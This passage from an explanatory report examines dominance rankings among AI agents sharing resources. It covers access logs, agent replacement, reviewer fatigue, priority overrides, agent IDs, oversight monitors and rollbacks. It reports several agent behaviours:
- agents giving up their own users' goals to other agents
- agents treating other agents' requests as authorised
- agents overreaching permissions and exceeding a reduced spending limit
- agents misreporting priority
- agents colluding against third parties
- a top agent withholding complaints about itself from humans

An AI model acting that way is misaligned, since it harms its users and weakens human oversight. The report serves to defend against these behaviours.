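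Totals can hide changes over time. If A always pressed and B always yielded in the first ten meetings, and they switched roles in the next ten, the overall gap is zero. A may also press more often just because its owner gives it more urgent work. To check for this, the operator could look only at meetings in which both jobs had the same written priority. Even then, the result would rank A and B only by access. To find out whether B changes its plans when A makes a suggestion, the operator would have to study their messages and later actions.

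### Replacing agents

If A has taken over, an operator may want to replace it, but the Chicken Coop newcomers suggest that a new agent under the same account name could inherit A's rank.

Replacing the whole group at once should work better, because no agent then has old habits to pass on. The operator could also give each newcomer a new name, but Rachum and colleagues did not test this, and experienced agents might respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar name.

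Replacing a whole group of LLM agents may not remove the order, because they can store it in shared notes. The founder of the message board in July handed its notes to a successor, and the agents in AI Village treated a file as evidence. Reid and colleagues warn that informal patterns can persist after the agents that introduced them are gone. The operator would therefore also have to review the notes, since deleting them all would throw away useful work. The operator could then check a new access log to see whether the old order had returned.

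### Whose goals agents give up

Yielding does little harm if all the agents work towards the same result. In the teams that Wang and colleagues studied, a team's score was that of its best submission. In one case, submission slots were scarce and a leader told a teammate to hold back. The delay didn't lower the team's score if another member had something better to submit.

When agents have different users, an agent that yields to another may give up something its user wanted. Two agents did this when they agreed to settle Anthropic's language dispute with a speed test. A lasting ranking could make such concessions routine. A low-ranked agent would give way without discussion, and its user might notice only that the service was slow.

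Agents also tend to treat a request from another agent as if somebody had authorised it. Reid and colleagues suggest rechecking authority at every sensitive step and giving each agent only the permissions its part of the task requires. For priority orderings, a designer could let agents trade places in a queue but require the user's consent before an agent drops or changes a task. A long enough wait can also defeat the user's purpose, so the agent should have to notify its user after waiting a set time.

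### Keeping up with requests for decisions

Every such notice takes someone's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 modelling study, contrasts a safety system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. The reviewer who gets 500 is likely to grow tired and start approving requests without reading them. The study models this fatigue and doesn't measure it in people, but other evidence is consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

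Even people who keep answering requests may not be exercising much judgment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Requests can also arrive faster than people can answer them, as happened to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

A ranking could reduce the number of requests that reach a person, but it could also affect which ones do. If the top agent collects the group's requests and forwards only a few, a complaint about the top agent may never arrive. Each agent should therefore have its own way to reach a person, with a limit on how often it can do so.

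Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the cap, the system could slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Pausing low-priority agents would worsen starvation, because they already wait longest. Slowing every agent equally would avoid this.

An operator can also test reviewers by planting requests they should reject. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 when they have plenty of time but only 9 under a normal workload, the workload is too heavy for the safeguard to work.

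### Written priorities and a human override

A written priority order is most reliable when the program that hands out the resource enforces it. An agent then can't get served sooner by pressing its claim, whatever the other agents expect it to do. Informal ranks could still form where the rule leaves something open, such as which of two equally urgent jobs goes first.

An override lets a person make exceptions, but people don't always use such powers well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let users write standing rules for what their agents could do. These rules blocked less overreach than both comparison systems, although only one difference remained statistically significant after correction. Under the users' rules, agents carried out 148 overreaching actions, 133 of which users had approved when asked. Most of the overreach therefore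 came from decisions the rules had left to users at the last moment. Designers of a priority ordering would do better to settle common cases in advance and keep the override for rare ones.

The person with the override should also have no stake in the outcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should approve it. Under this rule, the owner of a delayed agent wouldn't be allowed to move it to the front of a shared queue.

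A new order also has to reach agents that have already started work. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Similarly, a scheduler that reads priorities only when a job arrives would not apply a later override.

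### Identifiers that people can read and agents can't

An access log is useful only if its names are reliable. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose giving every running copy of an agent a unique ID, which could also link the agent to any helpers it creates. A separate step, identity binding, would connect the agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, much as a licence plate connects a car to its owner. Identity binding would also make it harder for an owner to gain extra turns by splitting one agent into several.

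But the same IDs could help agents form ranks. In Chicken Coop, dominance weakened as the researchers made it harder for agents to recognise their opponents. A permanent, visible ID would give agents the information they need to treat one partner as a superior and another as a subordinate.

The two uses don't require the same people and agents to see the ID. Chan and colleagues note that a trusted intermediary could hold identity information and release it only when somebody needs it. In a shared queue, the operator could record each agent's permanent ID while the other agents see a new random name at each meeting. The other agents would then have no lasting name to attach a reputation to, but the operator could still trace every action.

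Agents also use names for good purposes. Without names, they couldn't avoid a partner that had cheated them or remember whose turn it was, unless the operator kept that record for them. The protection would also be incomplete, because agents might recognise one another by their tasks or writing style, and in Bonabeau and colleagues' model ranks form even though individuals don't recognise each other.

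Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out valuable targets, and that linking agents to people threatens privacy.

### Stepping in and undoing the damage

Chan and colleagues define an oversight layer as a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface through which somebody can intervene. For a priority ordering, the monitor could compare the access log with the written order each day and alert a person when a low-priority agent dominates a high-priority one. One alert about a pattern would take much less attention than a request about every conflict. An oversight layer is useful even if only one company adopts it, unlike IDs, which other parties have to recognise. But Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore alerts that are too frequent or too complicated.

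Rollbacks would let people cancel or reverse an agent's actions. An operator could restore a file an agent overwrote out of turn, or return credits it took. But a rollback can't recover the time another agent spent waiting, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody can undo physical harm caused by a robot. Reversing an action also doesn't change what the agents have learned. If agent B has learned to yield to agent A, restoring B's files won't change that unless the operator also restores an earlier version of B.

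Chan and colleagues add that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, since somebody else would bear the cost of their mistakes. They suggest handling this as insurers do, for example by charging a premium or making the user pay part of the cost.

A commitment device, which enforces a promise between agents, could prevent some of these problems. Two agents could each deposit credits and lose them if they press out of turn, so neither would have to rely on the other's habits. Chan and colleagues warn that agents might use such tools to cooperate at other people's expense. Two bidders could use the same kind of deposit to enforce an agreement to take turns winning an auction.

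### What official guidance offers

The report by Reid and colleagues is the Australian government's most direct treatment of these risks. The government commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and published it in August 2026. It lists measures an operator could take, but it does not require any of them or make policy recommendations.

The report mainly distinguishes cases by who can act. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can set the order, keep the log and stop any agent. When several organisations share a system, each may have records of only its own agents. If A and B belong to different companies, each company's log may fail to show how often both agents pressed, so the companies would need a shared log and compatible IDs. The report also notes that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its priority or need, and the companies'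 agreement would have to address this.

On the open internet, no authority can require IDs or stop every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a few agents could gain lasting influence over shared infrastructure and use it to strengthen their position. They suggest ceilings, redistribution or resets as possible remedies. They say agents have not yet captured infrastructure this way at scale, although the concentration among Ethereum's builders shows that automated competition can produce something similar.

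The guidance may be premature for many organisations. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents to one another. The agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, where a company may have no written priority order and no log of which agent gave way.
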